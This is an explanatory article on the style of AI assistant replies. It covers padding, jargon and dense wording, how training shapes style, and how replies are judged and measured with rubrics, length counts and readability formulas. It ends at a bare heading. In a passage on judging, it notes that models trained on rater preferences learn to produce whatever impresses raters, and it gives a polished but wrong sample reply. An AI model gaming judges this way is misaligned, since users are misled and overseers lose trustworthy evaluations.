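# Style and communication quality in AI assistant replies

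## What communication quality means and how replies are judged

AI assistants, such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, are programs that answer requests in ordinary language. People tend to judge them by whether their answers are correct, but a correct answer can still be much longer than necessary or use words the reader doesn't understand. Communication quality is the degree to which readers can find, understand and use what a reply contains. Developers who want to improve it have to define and measure it separately from correctness, and much of that work depends on people or other models judging which reply reads better.

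### Four replies to one request

Suppose the manager of a small office asks an assistant, "Why did last night's backup fail?" The assistant can see from the server's logs that the backup disk filled up because on 3 September somebody switched off the job that deletes old backups. Here are four replies the assistant could send.

Reply A is plain and correct:

> The backup failed because the backup disk was full. The job that deletes backups older than 30 days has been off since 3 September, so old copies piled up. You can turn that job back on, run it once to free some space, then start the backup again. Your last complete backup is from two nights ago.

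Reply B is correct, with padding, headings and lists:

> **Overview**
>
> Great question! Backup failures can be stressful, and finding the cause is an important first step towards keeping your data safe. Here is a full breakdown of what went wrong last night.
>
> **What happened**
>
> - The nightly backup started on schedule.
> - Partway through, the backup disk ran out of space.
> - As a result, the backup failed.
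>
> **Root cause**
>
> - The job that deletes backups older than 30 days has been off since 3 September.
> - Because that job was off, old copies piled up.
> - Over time, those copies filled the disk.
>
> **Recommended next steps**
>
> 1. Turn the deletion job back on.
> 2. Run it once to free some space.
> 3. Start the backup again.
>
> **Summary**
>
> In short, the backup failed because the backup disk was full, and the disk was full because nothing was deleting old backups. Your last complete backup is from two nights ago. Regular backups are a key part of any data protection plan, so it is well worth fixing this soon. Let me know if you would like help with any of these steps!

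Reply C is correct, but terse and full of coined terms:

> The backup failed because its target ran out of space. The 30-day retention sweep hasn't run since 3 September, so old snapshots filled the space. The next steps are to turn the sweep back on, run it once to clear the old snapshots, and then rerun the backup. The last good backup is from two runs before the failed one.

Reply D is polished and wrong:

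> The backup failed because the server lost its connection to the backup disk shortly after 2 a.m. The program stopped partway through the copy to protect the files it had already saved. The connection came back a few minutes later and has been stable since, so you don't need to change anything. Tonight's backup will run at the usual time.

A manager who believes reply D does nothing. The disk stays full and tonight's backup fails as well.

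Style is how a reply presents its content, through its length, wording, sentence structure, formatting and tone. Substance is the content itself, including how correct, complete and relevant to the request it is. Replies A, B and C have almost the same substance but differ in style. Replies A and D are almost the same in style, since both are 60 words of everyday English, but only one of them is true.

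Verbosity is text that the reader doesn't need in order to have the request answered. Reply B is about 170 words long and states the cause of the failure three times. Compared with reply A, it adds only a compliment, a remark that backups matter and an offer of help. Length alone is not a fault, since a manager who had asked how to prevent another failure would need a longer answer than reply A. *Write for people* (2026), an essay in the software newsletter Normcore Tech, gives a real-world example from the notes that programmers attach to their changes. Any programmer would understand "Bumped dependencies" to mean that somebody updated the software packages a program relies on. The generated version of the same note takes 27 words, including "ongoing maintenance practices", and adds almost nothing the programmer can act on.

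Jargon means terms that the intended reader does not know, whether a field already uses them or the model has coined them. In reply C, "retention" and "snapshot" are standard words among people who run storage systems, while "drain once" seems to be the model's own shorthand for running the deletion job once. Compression means packing content into so few words that the text becomes harder to read. Reply C fits every fact in reply A into 26 words, but the manager has to work out that "target exhaustion" means a full disk and that "N-2" means two nights ago.

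Figurative phrasing can make a sentence harder to understand while saving very few words. A post on the forum LessWrong, *why does claude seem to make abstract things into actors*, pairs phrases from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, with plain translations. One phrase is "The files argue back, the talk doesn't," which the post translates as meaning that written files can contradict a live discussion. The post's translation is only one word longer than the original, which readers have to puzzle out. Most of the other translations are a good deal longer, so the figurative style does often save space.

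### Clarity depends on who is reading

The engineer who set up the office server might prefer reply C. Normcore Tech calls some jargon "a good, necessary shortcut between people in the same field", provided that they share a level of understanding, but objects when machines produce it for readers at many different levels. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist who built a translator for the style of coding assistants, makes a similar point in the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*. He found that many of the odd words already existed in some technical field and were simply unfamiliar to him. The style is hard for newcomers because of how often the words appear, how they are combined, and how tightly they are packed into sentences. People who use coding assistants all day learn to understand it immediately.

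Readers' vocabulary also changes. Deng now catches himself calling things "byte-identical", and a start-up founder in Mint's *Now we're all starting to talk like AI chatbots too* keeps a whiteboard tally of colleagues who say "load-bearing". Terms like these were jargon to these people a year ago and no longer are, but they are still jargon to the office manager.

To judge whether a reply is clear, we have to specify who will read it and what that person already knows, which includes more than vocabulary. *Have you ever noticed Claudish speech?* (slhck.info, 2026), a blog post by a regular user of Claude, reports that when somebody corrects a report and asks for a second version, Claude tends to write it for a person who has studied the first. It labels findings "Revised" or "Retracted", and it once used a heading to say that an earlier draft had misstated the cause. A newcomer to the report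 can't tell what was retracted, even though every word is ordinary English.

### How a model comes to write as it does

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, across an enormous quantity of mostly human text. This gives it human habits of style. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, cite psycholinguistic research finding that human language balances ease of production with ease of understanding. A model that imitates human text should inherit much of that balance.

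A pretrained model continues a text and does not reliably answer a request, so the developer next trains it on good replies that people have written or selected for a range of sample requests. The model learns from these examples what an answer looks like, and it also picks up their style, so if the examples open with a compliment, its replies will too.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. The model produces two replies to the same request, and a human rater chooses the better one. The developer collects many of these preference comparisons and uses them to train a reward model, a second model that takes a request and a reply and returns a score. Training adjusts the reward model until it tends to score the replies raters preferred above those they rejected. The assistant then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring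 kinds of reply more likely. This lets a limited number of human choices guide training on far more replies, which no rater ever sees. The reward model also picks up the raters' habits. If they chose replies with headings because headings look thorough, it will score headings highly. Clark and colleagues cite earlier research which found that training on human feedback rewards longer replies.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model's score with an automatic check, such as whether the model reached the known answer to a mathematics problem or whether its program passes the tests. A check for the backup question might be whether the reply gives a full disk as the cause. Replies A, B and C would pass, and reply D would fail. Training on that check would reward writing like reply A no more than writing like reply C.

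Clark and colleagues speculate that this explains the dense style of recent models. In RLVR, no person judges the replies, and a model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so wording that packs more into fewer tokens may have an advantage during training. In a small experiment, they showed that a length penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows with the length of the reply, pushes a model towards shorter grammatical variants. They could not observe how companies trained the commercial models, so they don't know whether that training applied any comparable pressure.

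A rival guess is that human choices are to blame. In *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, cmart (2026) wonders whether Claude's punchy style came from people choosing the better-sounding of two sentences a few million times. He doubts it, because writers have competed for readers for centuries and their writing did not drift in that direction. This guess implies that training has had too much of a bad kind of human judgement of style, while the other account implies that it needs more human judgement. Both could be partly right, since the punchy phrases and the dense grammar may have different origins.

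### How people and models compare replies

Developers use preference comparisons to rank finished models as well as to train new ones. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known public example, a website where a visitor types any request and receives answers from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for one answer, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad", and only then learns which models wrote them. The designers asked for comparisons because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to score answers on the same scale, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they like better. Between April 2023 and January 2024 the site collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people on more than 50 models.

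The simplest summary of such votes is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which one model's reply is preferred. It means little unless the reader knows the opponent. Chiang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 Turbo, then the strongest model on the site, had a win rate of 68% against an earlier version of GPT-4 and 90% against a small open model, Mistral 7B. To rank many models together, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which converts results between pairs into a single score for each competitor.

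Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use an LLM judge instead. An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to compare two replies or grade one, sometimes against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Unlike a reward model, it doesn't need to be trained on preference comparisons, so developers can use a general-purpose model with a prompt. Chiang and colleagues mention two early tests, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, that used GPT-4 in place of human judges.

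Chiang and colleagues report that votes by visitors to their website agree well with those of expert raters, but the votes don't include reasons. Someone who prefers reply A to reply B may have liked its brevity, or may have missed that the two agree on every fact.

### From padding to density

Until about 2024, users complained mainly about padding of the kind in reply B, along with a few overused words such as "delve". Developers then moved more of their training to verifiable rewards. By the middle of 2026, users were also complaining about dense, jargon-laden replies, above all from Claude. They called the style "Claudish", a name slhck.info tentatively credits to Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. *Ha nacido el "Claudés"*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, dates the surge to the arrival of Claude Fable 5 and describes Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant,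 as plainer.

The complaints are anecdotal. In June 2026 slhck.info described "highly compressed half-sentences" with nouns in place of adjectives and no flow, and quoted an instruction to cap some handlers "so a hung study can't wedge the deep-link". The style seemed to get worse after Claude had done long stretches of reasoning or tool use. In August, The AI Downside's *'It Answers in Poetry Now'* (2026) gathered a week of Reddit posts. One user had repeatedly asked for a summary in simpler language, another had to look up words to follow the newest Claude models, and a third estimated that half or more of a typical response was "poetry" and that one point in six answered the question. These reports show what annoyed some heavy users, but not how common the problem is, because The AI Downside exists to document AI's faults and people who are content with a product seldom post about it.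 The complaints did prompt measurement, and Clark and colleagues have since found several hard-to-read constructions more often in recent models' output than in human writing.

Users complain that the same models are both wordy and too dense, sometimes in one post. Both complaints can be true of a single reply, because a long reply can consist of cryptic sentences. AI prose may also have a fault that neither complaint describes. In *Asides on AI prose quality*, a thread on a forum for the Julia programming language, one participant had an AI model reduce another's paragraph to a single sentence about density and word count. The paragraph's writer objected that the summary had missed his point, which was about organisation. He said AI prose gives details too much emphasis and central ideas too little.

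### When style sways the judge

A developer who wants to fix any of this needs someone to judge which replies are better, and style can influence that judgement. Suppose a rater compares replies A and D without access to the server's logs. Both are short and easy to follow, but D brings better news, and the rater has no grounds for preferring the true one. The same rater may take the headings in B as a sign of care when comparing it with A, and may mistake the unfamiliar terms in C for expertise. Similarly, according to slhck.info, the layout of web pages that people now generate with AI seems to lend the content more credibility than it often deserves.

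If a developer trains a reward model on such choices, the assistant learns to produce whatever impressed the raters. It will win more often in a later test with similar raters, which looks like progress. An LLM judge without the logs is no more able than the raters to catch the error in reply D.

Better-informed raters solve part of the problem. An engineer with the logs open will reject reply D. But the engineer also knows what a retention sweep is, so they find reply C clear and may even prefer it because it is short. The office manager who asked the question couldn't understand it. To find out whether a reply is both right and readable, the developer needs a rater who can check the facts and a rater who knows no more than the manager, and one person can rarely be both.

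## Setting a standard for how a reply should read

Raters can't grade replies consistently until somebody writes down what a good reply looks like. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have published guidance on how their models should write. Much of it is too general to grade with, but it shows what the companies are aiming for and which faults they have noticed in their own models.

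Most of the guidance is for app developers, the people and businesses that build products on a company's model. The assistant that answered the office manager could be one of these products. A small software firm might have built it on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI (2025) sets out how its models should behave in a long public document called the Model Spec. The first version dealt with length in one line, which *On OpenAI's Model Spec* reproduces: "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". A reader could cite "thorough" to defend reply B or "efficient" to defend reply A. In a summary of a later version, OpenAI describes the default tone as warm, empathetic and helpful, and says its formatting advice aims for "clarity and usability". Few people would object to any of this, but it wouldn't settle many arguments about a particular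 reply.

If a user asks for code and says nothing about style, a model could explain the code at length or just supply it. OpenAI argues that the model could in theory work out the better choice from general principles, but that doing so on the fly is impractical and makes the model less predictable. OpenAI therefore publishes defaults, so app developers know what to expect if they give no instructions of their own.

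OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, a guide to the models the company released in November 2026, is much more specific. It includes sample text that app developers can copy into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. In one sample, OpenAI tells the model to cover the key points first, use the active voice, keep related details together and give the user enough context to follow its reasoning. It also tells the model to avoid references that make sense only later in the reply.

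The same prompt includes an instruction to use the terms "the user and sources use", which is difficult when the two use different terms. The office manager talks about backups and disks, while the server's logs may use terms like "retention" and "snapshots". A model could write reply C if it takes its words from the logs, or reply A if it takes them from the manager. OpenAI allows specialist language where it makes an explanation more precise, but a precise term doesn't help a reader who doesn't know it.

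A second prompt covers emails and other text the user will send to someone else. OpenAI points out that this reader probably lacks the user's background knowledge, so the model should supply it. The third prompt is for long tasks, where OpenAI has found that the model can carry shorthand from its own reasoning into the final answer. The model should treat that answer as the user's first look at the work and write it afresh, without the jargon or abbreviations it used while working. Claude users had already complained about the same fault in reports that assumed the reader knew an earlier draft.

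Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* describes how the model already communicates. According to Anthropic, the model's reports on long tasks state plainly what it did, what it found and what it needs from the user. Anthropic presents this as a selling point, but it would also work as a standard, because a grader can check a report for each item.

Anthropic and OpenAI both warn app developers that old instructions may not suit new models. *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic asks developers to revisit their formatting rules in its guide to Claude Fable 5.1. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* compares OpenAI's guides to GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI described the earlier model as tending to use lists, tables and Markdown, the symbols that software turns into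 headings and bullet points. For apps that need prose, it supplied a prompt asking for "clear, concise paragraphs", with lists only for parallel or sequential material. The newer model is more concise by default, so OpenAI now suggests that developers reconsider instructions such as "be concise".

An instruction like that tells the model to change its usual behaviour, so the result depends on what that behaviour was. The same instruction that trimmed one model's padded reply could turn the next model's reply into something like reply C. A standard that describes the finished reply lasts longer, because it still applies when the model changes.

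### When users and app developers want different things

Suppose the software firm's system prompt limits every reply to three sentences, and the manager asks for a full explanation. OpenAI ranks instructions to settle such conflicts. Its own fixed rules come first, then other instructions that only OpenAI can give, then the app developer's, then the user's. The manager therefore gets three sentences, but would get the full explanation if the system prompt set no limit.

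Guidelines rank below the user's instructions and are defaults that a user can override without mentioning them. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. By the same logic, a manager who describes a problem in everyday words gives the model a reason to avoid storage jargon.

When the same person gives two conflicting instructions, the model should follow the later one. It should not treat quoted text as instructions unless someone with the authority to do so tells it to. This matters for style because people often paste documents containing writing advice meant for someone else. Anthropic has evidently seen models get this wrong, since its guide recommends marking which text the user has pasted in apps where Opus 5.5 follows instructions inside pasted text.

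OpenAI trusts competition to keep app developers from restricting users too much, because it expects users to leave products that do. That argument is weaker when users didn't choose the product. An office manager whose employer bought the help-desk software can't easily leave, so the software firm should test its three-sentence limit on replies with people like the manager before imposing it.

### What the companies claim for their new models

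Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced the model on 22 September, and press coverage repeated several claims about its writing. Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance* reports Anthropic's claim that the model writes more clearly than Opus 5, after feedback that answers were sometimes hard to follow. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* reports claims that it puts key information earlier and follows writing instructions more closely. The earlier placement is meant to make replies easier to scan, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet*. Anthropic also says the model uses fewer heavy turns of phrase, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 écrit moins “comme une IA”* on the French site menow.fr.

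OpenAI's main claim is that GPT-6.2 Astra is "more concise and direct by default than earlier models". Anyone tired of reply B may welcome that, but a concise reply can still be as hard to read as reply C.

These are the companies' claims about products they sell, and some are easier to check than others. An outsider could test whether key information comes earlier by comparing where the sentence that answers the question appears in replies from the old and new models. They could test whether a model follows writing instructions by asking for a reply without headings and checking for them. Testing whether a model is easier to understand requires readers. One early tester, the software developer Sean Heintz, told Help Net Security's readers that its code comments were "short and useful instead of long and prose-heavy". He was judging text written for programmers like him, so his praise is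 weak evidence that an office manager would find the model's replies easier to understand.

OpenAI has also published tests that measure how well models follow its own standard, the Model Spec, whose defaults include style (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). A high score would show that a model writes as OpenAI asked, but only readers can judge whether OpenAI asked for the right things.

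### Controls for app developers and users

App developers can change how a model writes without retraining it. The system prompt is the most flexible control, since they can put any instruction in it. OpenAI also provides a verbosity setting that controls the length of replies. In its guide to GPT-5.5, an earlier model, OpenAI gives medium as the default and says low is often a better starting point for concise replies.

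A token cap also limits length, but it is a poor way to get a short reply because the model stops at the cap whether or not it has finished. With Claude Opus 5.5, thinking tokens count towards the cap even if nobody sees them, and Anthropic warns that a cap chosen for an older model can cut replies off. Reply A gives the date of the last complete backup in its final sentence, so if a cap cut the reply off, the manager would lose that date first.

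Both companies let app developers set the model's effort, which is roughly how much it thinks before answering. Anthropic has given claude.ai users a similar control. Effort can affect length, but it isn't a style setting. Carl Bennett of Deloitte Consulting said in Help Net Security that on one kind of analysis, low effort matched the higher settings with half the output. His figure may include thinking that the client never reads.

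ChatGPT users can save lasting preferences as Custom Instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI advised everyday users that naming the audience or the format shapes a reply more than detailed instructions do, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking*. ChatGPT also has style presets. AI Unpacker's *60 Best Writing Styles for ChatGPT Prompts (2026 Edition)* (2026) lists Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical among them, though the site advises readers to check such details with the vendor.

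A preset or verbosity setting doesn't describe the reader, so a manager who chose "Efficient" might get reply A or reply C. The manager would do better to save a sentence such as "I run an office and have never managed a server", which would make reply A more likely.

### Turning "be clear" into a rubric

A rubric for clarity also starts with a description of the reader. For the backup question, the developer might write: "The reader manages a small office, can follow instructions on a screen, has never managed a storage system and hasn't seen the server's logs." This is more useful than "a non-technical user" because graders can see what the reader can already do as well as what they don't know.

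Next, the developer states what the reader must be able to do after one reading. The manager should be able to tell a colleague why the backup failed, carry out the repair, and say which night's files the office could restore if the server broke today. The developer has to choose what goes on this list, because the manager only asked why the backup failed. A developer who thinks an outside technician will do the repair would write a different list.

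The developer then writes criteria that two graders would apply the same way. "The reply is clear" fails this test because each grader has to decide what "clear" means. "The first sentence gives the cause" leaves much less room for disagreement, and it turns OpenAI's advice about key points into a yes-or-no check.

Jargon is harder to grade because people who know a term tend to forget that others don't. So that graders don't have to guess, the developer can show the replies to a few office managers beforehand, ask them to underline every word they couldn't explain to a colleague, and tell the graders to count any underlined word as a failure.

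Some criteria should describe what the reply leaves out. If every criterion rewards something the reply includes, extra text can never lose marks, and training a model on the rubric encourages longer replies. The reply to the manager shouldn't repeat itself, and every sentence should help with at least one of the three tasks.

Before using the rubric, two people should grade a few replies separately and compare their answers to each criterion. Suppose the developer had borrowed OpenAI's rule that lists are for parallel or sequential material. One grader might read the three bullet points under "Root cause" in Reply B as a sequence of events, and the other as a single explanation split into pieces. The developer could replace the rule with a ban on headings in replies of fewer than 200 words. That limit is arbitrary, but both graders can check it by counting words.

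These are the resulting criteria, with the grades for the three correct replies:

| Criterion | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The first sentence gives the cause. | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2. The reply gives every step of the repair, in order. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. The reply says which night the last complete backup is from. | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. The reply contains no word that the managers underlined. | Yes | Yes | No |
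| 5. No sentence merely repeats an earlier one. | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6. Every sentence helps with at least one of the three tasks. | Yes | No | Yes |
| 7. A reply of fewer than 200 words has no headings. | Yes | No | Yes |

The grades for criterion 4 assume that the managers underlined "retention sweep" and "snapshots" in reply C and nothing in the other two. Reply B fails criterion 1 because it opens with "Great question!" and doesn't mention the full disk until about 40 words in. Reply C fails criterion 3 because it gives the time as a number of backup runs ago, so the manager has to work out which night that was.

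Reply A meets all seven criteria, reply C meets five and reply B meets three, but reply B is more useful to this reader than reply C. The manager could skim reply B and still repair the backup, but might have to ask somebody what reply C meant. Adding up the grades gives every fault equal weight, even though a fault that can prevent the repair is more serious than one that wastes time.

One solution is to make criteria 2, 3 and 4 compulsory, because a reply that fails any of them may leave the manager unable to do one of the tasks. This rules out reply C. The developer can then rank the remaining replies on the other four criteria, and reply A beats reply B on all four.

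A different reader would change the result. If the reader were the engineer who set up the server, criterion 4 would no longer count against reply C, since the engineer would underline nothing in it. The developer would also have to decide whether an engineer needs the night spelled out.

None of the seven criteria covers whether a reply is true, and reply D would meet several of them. The engineer with the logs should check the facts first, then send only the correct replies to be graded on style.

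### One default or a style for each reader

After writing one rubric, a developer has to decide how many more to write. A single default style is predictable, which was OpenAI's reason for having defaults, and it needs only one rubric to test. It also suits text that people pass on. The manager may forward the reply to a technician or a colleague, and a style tailored to the manager may not suit them.

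The case for adapting style to the reader is that no single style suits both an engineer and an office manager. OpenAI says that app developers can tune the tone of GPT-6.2 Astra to anything from a professional colleague to a more conversational assistant. But the model often has only a sentence or two from which to guess who the reader is, and a casual question from an engineer may look just like one from an office manager.

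If the assistant guesses wrong, an engineer who receives reply A loses a few seconds, but a manager who receives reply C may be stuck. This is a good reason to write for the less expert reader by default and use technical shorthand only when the user asks for it or clearly uses it. The argument is weaker for a tool that only engineers use, because those few seconds add up over hundreds of replies a day.

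### Principles or lists of banned phrases

A developer can also write the standard as a list of phrases the model mustn't use. A program can enforce the list, and graders won't disagree about whether a phrase appears. The list can also ban the specific phrases that annoy people. Someone who has read "load-bearing" ten times today wants the model to stop using it, and a principle about plain language may not achieve that.

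A ban doesn't tell the model what to write instead. Southern reports that Anthropic has noticed a similar problem in web design, where vague requests to avoid a generic AI look often replace one default with another. The same can happen with words. According to menow.fr, Opus 5.5 uses far fewer dashes than Opus 5 but many more hedging words. Ban lists also go out of date as models change, and they catch legitimate uses, such as describing a wall as "load-bearing".

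Even a perfect list would leave out many of the faults that make a reply hard to read. Reply B could lose its opening compliment and still state the cause three times. A list also wouldn't improve the organisation of a reply that gives minor details as much weight as its main point.

Broad principles have the opposite weakness, as the line about being "thorough but efficient" showed. But OpenAI believes that newer models need less detailed direction. Eric Provencher, who works on developer experience there, says in *OpenAI Publishes Model Guide for GPT-6 Family* (2026) that "overly specific guidance can now hinder results where it previously helped". He attributes the change to models' better understanding of nuance and ambiguity. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues more broadly that a useful public document has to do more than list rules, because different parts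 of a model's behaviour need different treatment.

Provencher's remark is one company's account of its own models, and it is about instructions to a model. Graders still need specific criteria to agree with each other. A developer can follow both pieces of advice by describing the reader and the tasks to the model and giving the graders the detailed rubric. A short list of banned phrases can also help with a habit that users keep complaining about, provided that somebody checks what replaces the phrases and removes the ban once the habit is gone.

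### Brevity or completeness

A reply should contain only what the reader needs, but a developer who isn't sure what that is has to risk including too much or too little. A shorter reply saves every reader time and makes the answer easier to find. The user can ask for anything it leaves out, but can't recover time spent reading an unnecessarily long reply.

That argument depends on the user noticing what is missing. A manager who learns only that the disk was full might delete a few files and never discover that the deletion job is off, so the disk would soon fill again. Someone who receives an email the assistant drafted may not be able to ask the assistant anything. In both cases, one more sentence in the first reply would be less trouble than the misunderstanding.

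OpenAI's guidance for GPT-6.2 suggests that the emphasis has shifted from cutting padding towards preventing overly terse replies. OpenAI made the model more concise by default, and most of its writing advice is now about supplying what a terse reply leaves out, such as context, background and a self-contained final answer. Users' complaints have likewise moved from padding towards density.

The list of tasks is a better guide for the developer than a word count. If the manager has to carry out the repair, a reply without the three steps is too short. If a technician will do it, the manager needs only the cause and a message to forward, which should give the steps in the technician's own terms.

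## Measuring length, jargon and reading difficulty in the text

The backup assistant's developer can pay people to grade a few hundred replies against its rubric, but the assistant may send that many in an hour. A program can count the words, syllables or rare phrases in all of them. Counting costs little and gives the same result every time, so it helps the developer compare two versions of a model or check the effect of a new system prompt. But the counts describe only the text, and the developer still has to work out what they mean for a reader.

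### Length beyond a sufficient answer

The number of words in a reply doesn't separate verbosity from content the reader needs. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, deal with this by first writing a minimal sufficient answer to each request. They define it as the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and sufficient for a typical user. If the model's reply is L characters long and the minimal answer is B characters long, the excess length is:

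max(0, L − B)

Because of the zero, a model gains nothing by writing less than the minimal answer. For the question "What is the largest planet in our solar system?", the minimal answer is "Jupiter", which has 7 characters. "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." has 50, so its excess is 43.

Borisov and colleagues wrote 304 requests for which a short answer is enough. Sixty are unclear messages, such as "help" or a row of dots, where the model should ask what the user wants. Another 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code or one command. The team rewrote or dropped requests when they kept disagreeing about the minimal answer. They sent the requests to 76 models, counting a model twice if they ran it both with and without reasoning. For each model, they took the median length beyond the minimal answer in each group of requests, then averaged the three medians.

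These are some of the results, in characters of excess length:

| Model | Average | Unclear messages | Single facts | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 100.7 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 539.8 | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

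GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest average of the 76 models, and GLM-4.5 had the highest. Within these averages, results varied widely by kind of request. GPT-5 gave the briefest answers to questions about single facts, but it wrote at length when a request was unclear. Gemini 3 Flash answered the message "42" with a list that included the atomic number of molybdenum and the shirt number of the baseball player Jackie Robinson.

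Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation was weak (0.21 across the 57 models with known release dates). Reasoning had no consistent effect. It barely changed the average for Claude Opus 4.5, tripled it for Qwen-Plus and halved it for DeepSeek V3.2. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is of little use for choosing a model now, but the method still works.

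A small excess is weak evidence of verbosity. Several models had a median excess of 40 to 50 characters on single facts, which is about what answering in one full sentence adds, and few users would call that padding. An excess of several hundred characters on a question with a one-word answer is much better evidence.

Borisov and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were correct, because they considered the questions easy enough for any modern assistant. A program that replied "Jupiter" to all 304 requests would therefore score better than every model they tested.

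A minimal answer is also harder to write for a question like the office manager's. If the manager only wants to know the cause, "The backup disk was full" is enough, and the other 52 of reply A's 57 words are excess. If the manager has to carry out the repair, reply A is close to the minimum. By that standard, reply B, which has 164 words without its headings, has 107 too many, and reply C, which has 60, has three too many. A developer who looked only at length would think reply C nearly as good as reply A.

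### A formula for reading difficulty

Readability formulas try to estimate how hard a text is from features that are easy to count. The Flesch–Kincaid formula uses the length of sentences and the length of words:

Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The result is a US school grade. A text that scores 5 should suit a fifth-grader, who is about ten years old.

Reply A has 57 words, 4 sentences and 72 syllables. That is 14.25 words per sentence and 1.26 syllables per word, so its grade is 5.56 + 14.91 − 15.59, or about 4.9. The table gives the same calculation for replies B and C. The calculation excludes headings, counts each list item as a sentence and counts the syllables in numbers as read aloud.

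| | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 57 | 4 | 72 | 14.25 | 1.26 | 4.9 |
| Reply B | 164 | 16 | 217 | 10.25 | 1.32 | 4.0 |
| Reply C | 60 | 4 | 76 | 15.00 | 1.27 | 5.2 |

Reply B scores as the easiest of the three because its list items are short sentences. The formula doesn't measure how many sentences a reply has or whether they repeat each other. Reply C scores only a third of a grade harder than reply A, despite its jargon.

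The formula doesn't detect the jargon in reply C because the words are short. "Sweep" and "job" each have one syllable, so replacing one with the other doesn't change the grade. Coined terms are often made of short, common words. One of the instructions that slhck.info quoted from Claude, "so a hung study can't wedge the deep-link", has 8 words and 10 syllables. Scored as a sentence, it gets a grade of 2.3, a level suitable for a seven-year-old.

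Word order doesn't affect the grade either, so a reply would get the same grade with the words of every sentence reversed. The formula is still a quick way to find replies with very long sentences or many long words. But a developer who tells a model to lower the grade of its replies may just get the same content cut into shorter sentences.

### Constructions that are harder to read

Clark and colleagues took their measures from psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. They picked constructions that earlier experiments had linked with slower or more difficult reading, then counted how often models use them. These are the constructions, with examples from the models' replies:

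| What they counted | Example |
|---|---|
| Pairs of neighbouring words that never occur in a large collection of reference text | "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" |
| Words that are hard to predict from the two words before them | "idempotent config reinstalls" |
| Long distances between words that belong together grammatically | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords." |
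| Object relative clauses, especially those without "that" | "the job you hate" |
| Stacks of three or more nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" |
| Verbs made from nouns | "calendar it" |
| Lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need a living one | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." |

In the sentence about the guitar, the reader has to remember "guitar" for eight words before finding out what it does. A stack of nouns can be hard to read because the reader has to work out which nouns belong together. Clark and colleagues give the newspaper headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim", in which a squad seems to be helping a dog bite somebody.

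An object relative clause describes a thing by saying who or what acts on it, as in "the house that the contractors built". Writers can leave out "that", which saves a word but removes a sign that a clause is starting. Using a noun as a verb can also save words, as in "calendar it" for "put it on your calendar". So can a figurative verb, as when a programmer writes that a problem "bites" instead of explaining that it causes trouble in certain cases.

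Three of these counts can measure coined jargon: rare word pairs, stacked nouns and verbs made from nouns. Counting rare pairs solves part of the problem with the Flesch–Kincaid formula. "Verified" and "red" are familiar words that people seldom put together. Programmers call a failing test "red", so the example seems to mean that somebody ran every test on the original code and confirmed that it failed. Claude Opus 5 used the phrase four times in one conversation. Similarly, "retention sweep" is much rarer than the common word "sweep".

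A rare pair of words isn't always hard to understand. One example from Clark and colleagues, a sentence about qualities that students can't develop "through rigid worksheets", is clear. Their examples of verbs made from nouns include "calendar it", but also "mirrors" and "cushions", which most readers have seen many times. A program that counts all these cases gives a rate for the construction, but only some of them will confuse readers.

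The rare-pair count also depends on the reference text. For coding replies, Clark and colleagues used text from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites that many programmers use. A phrase that is common there doesn't count as rare, even if the reader is an office manager. The firm could use a reference text that suits its readers, such as a large collection of emails and instructions written by office staff.

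### Fourteen models and three kinds of writing

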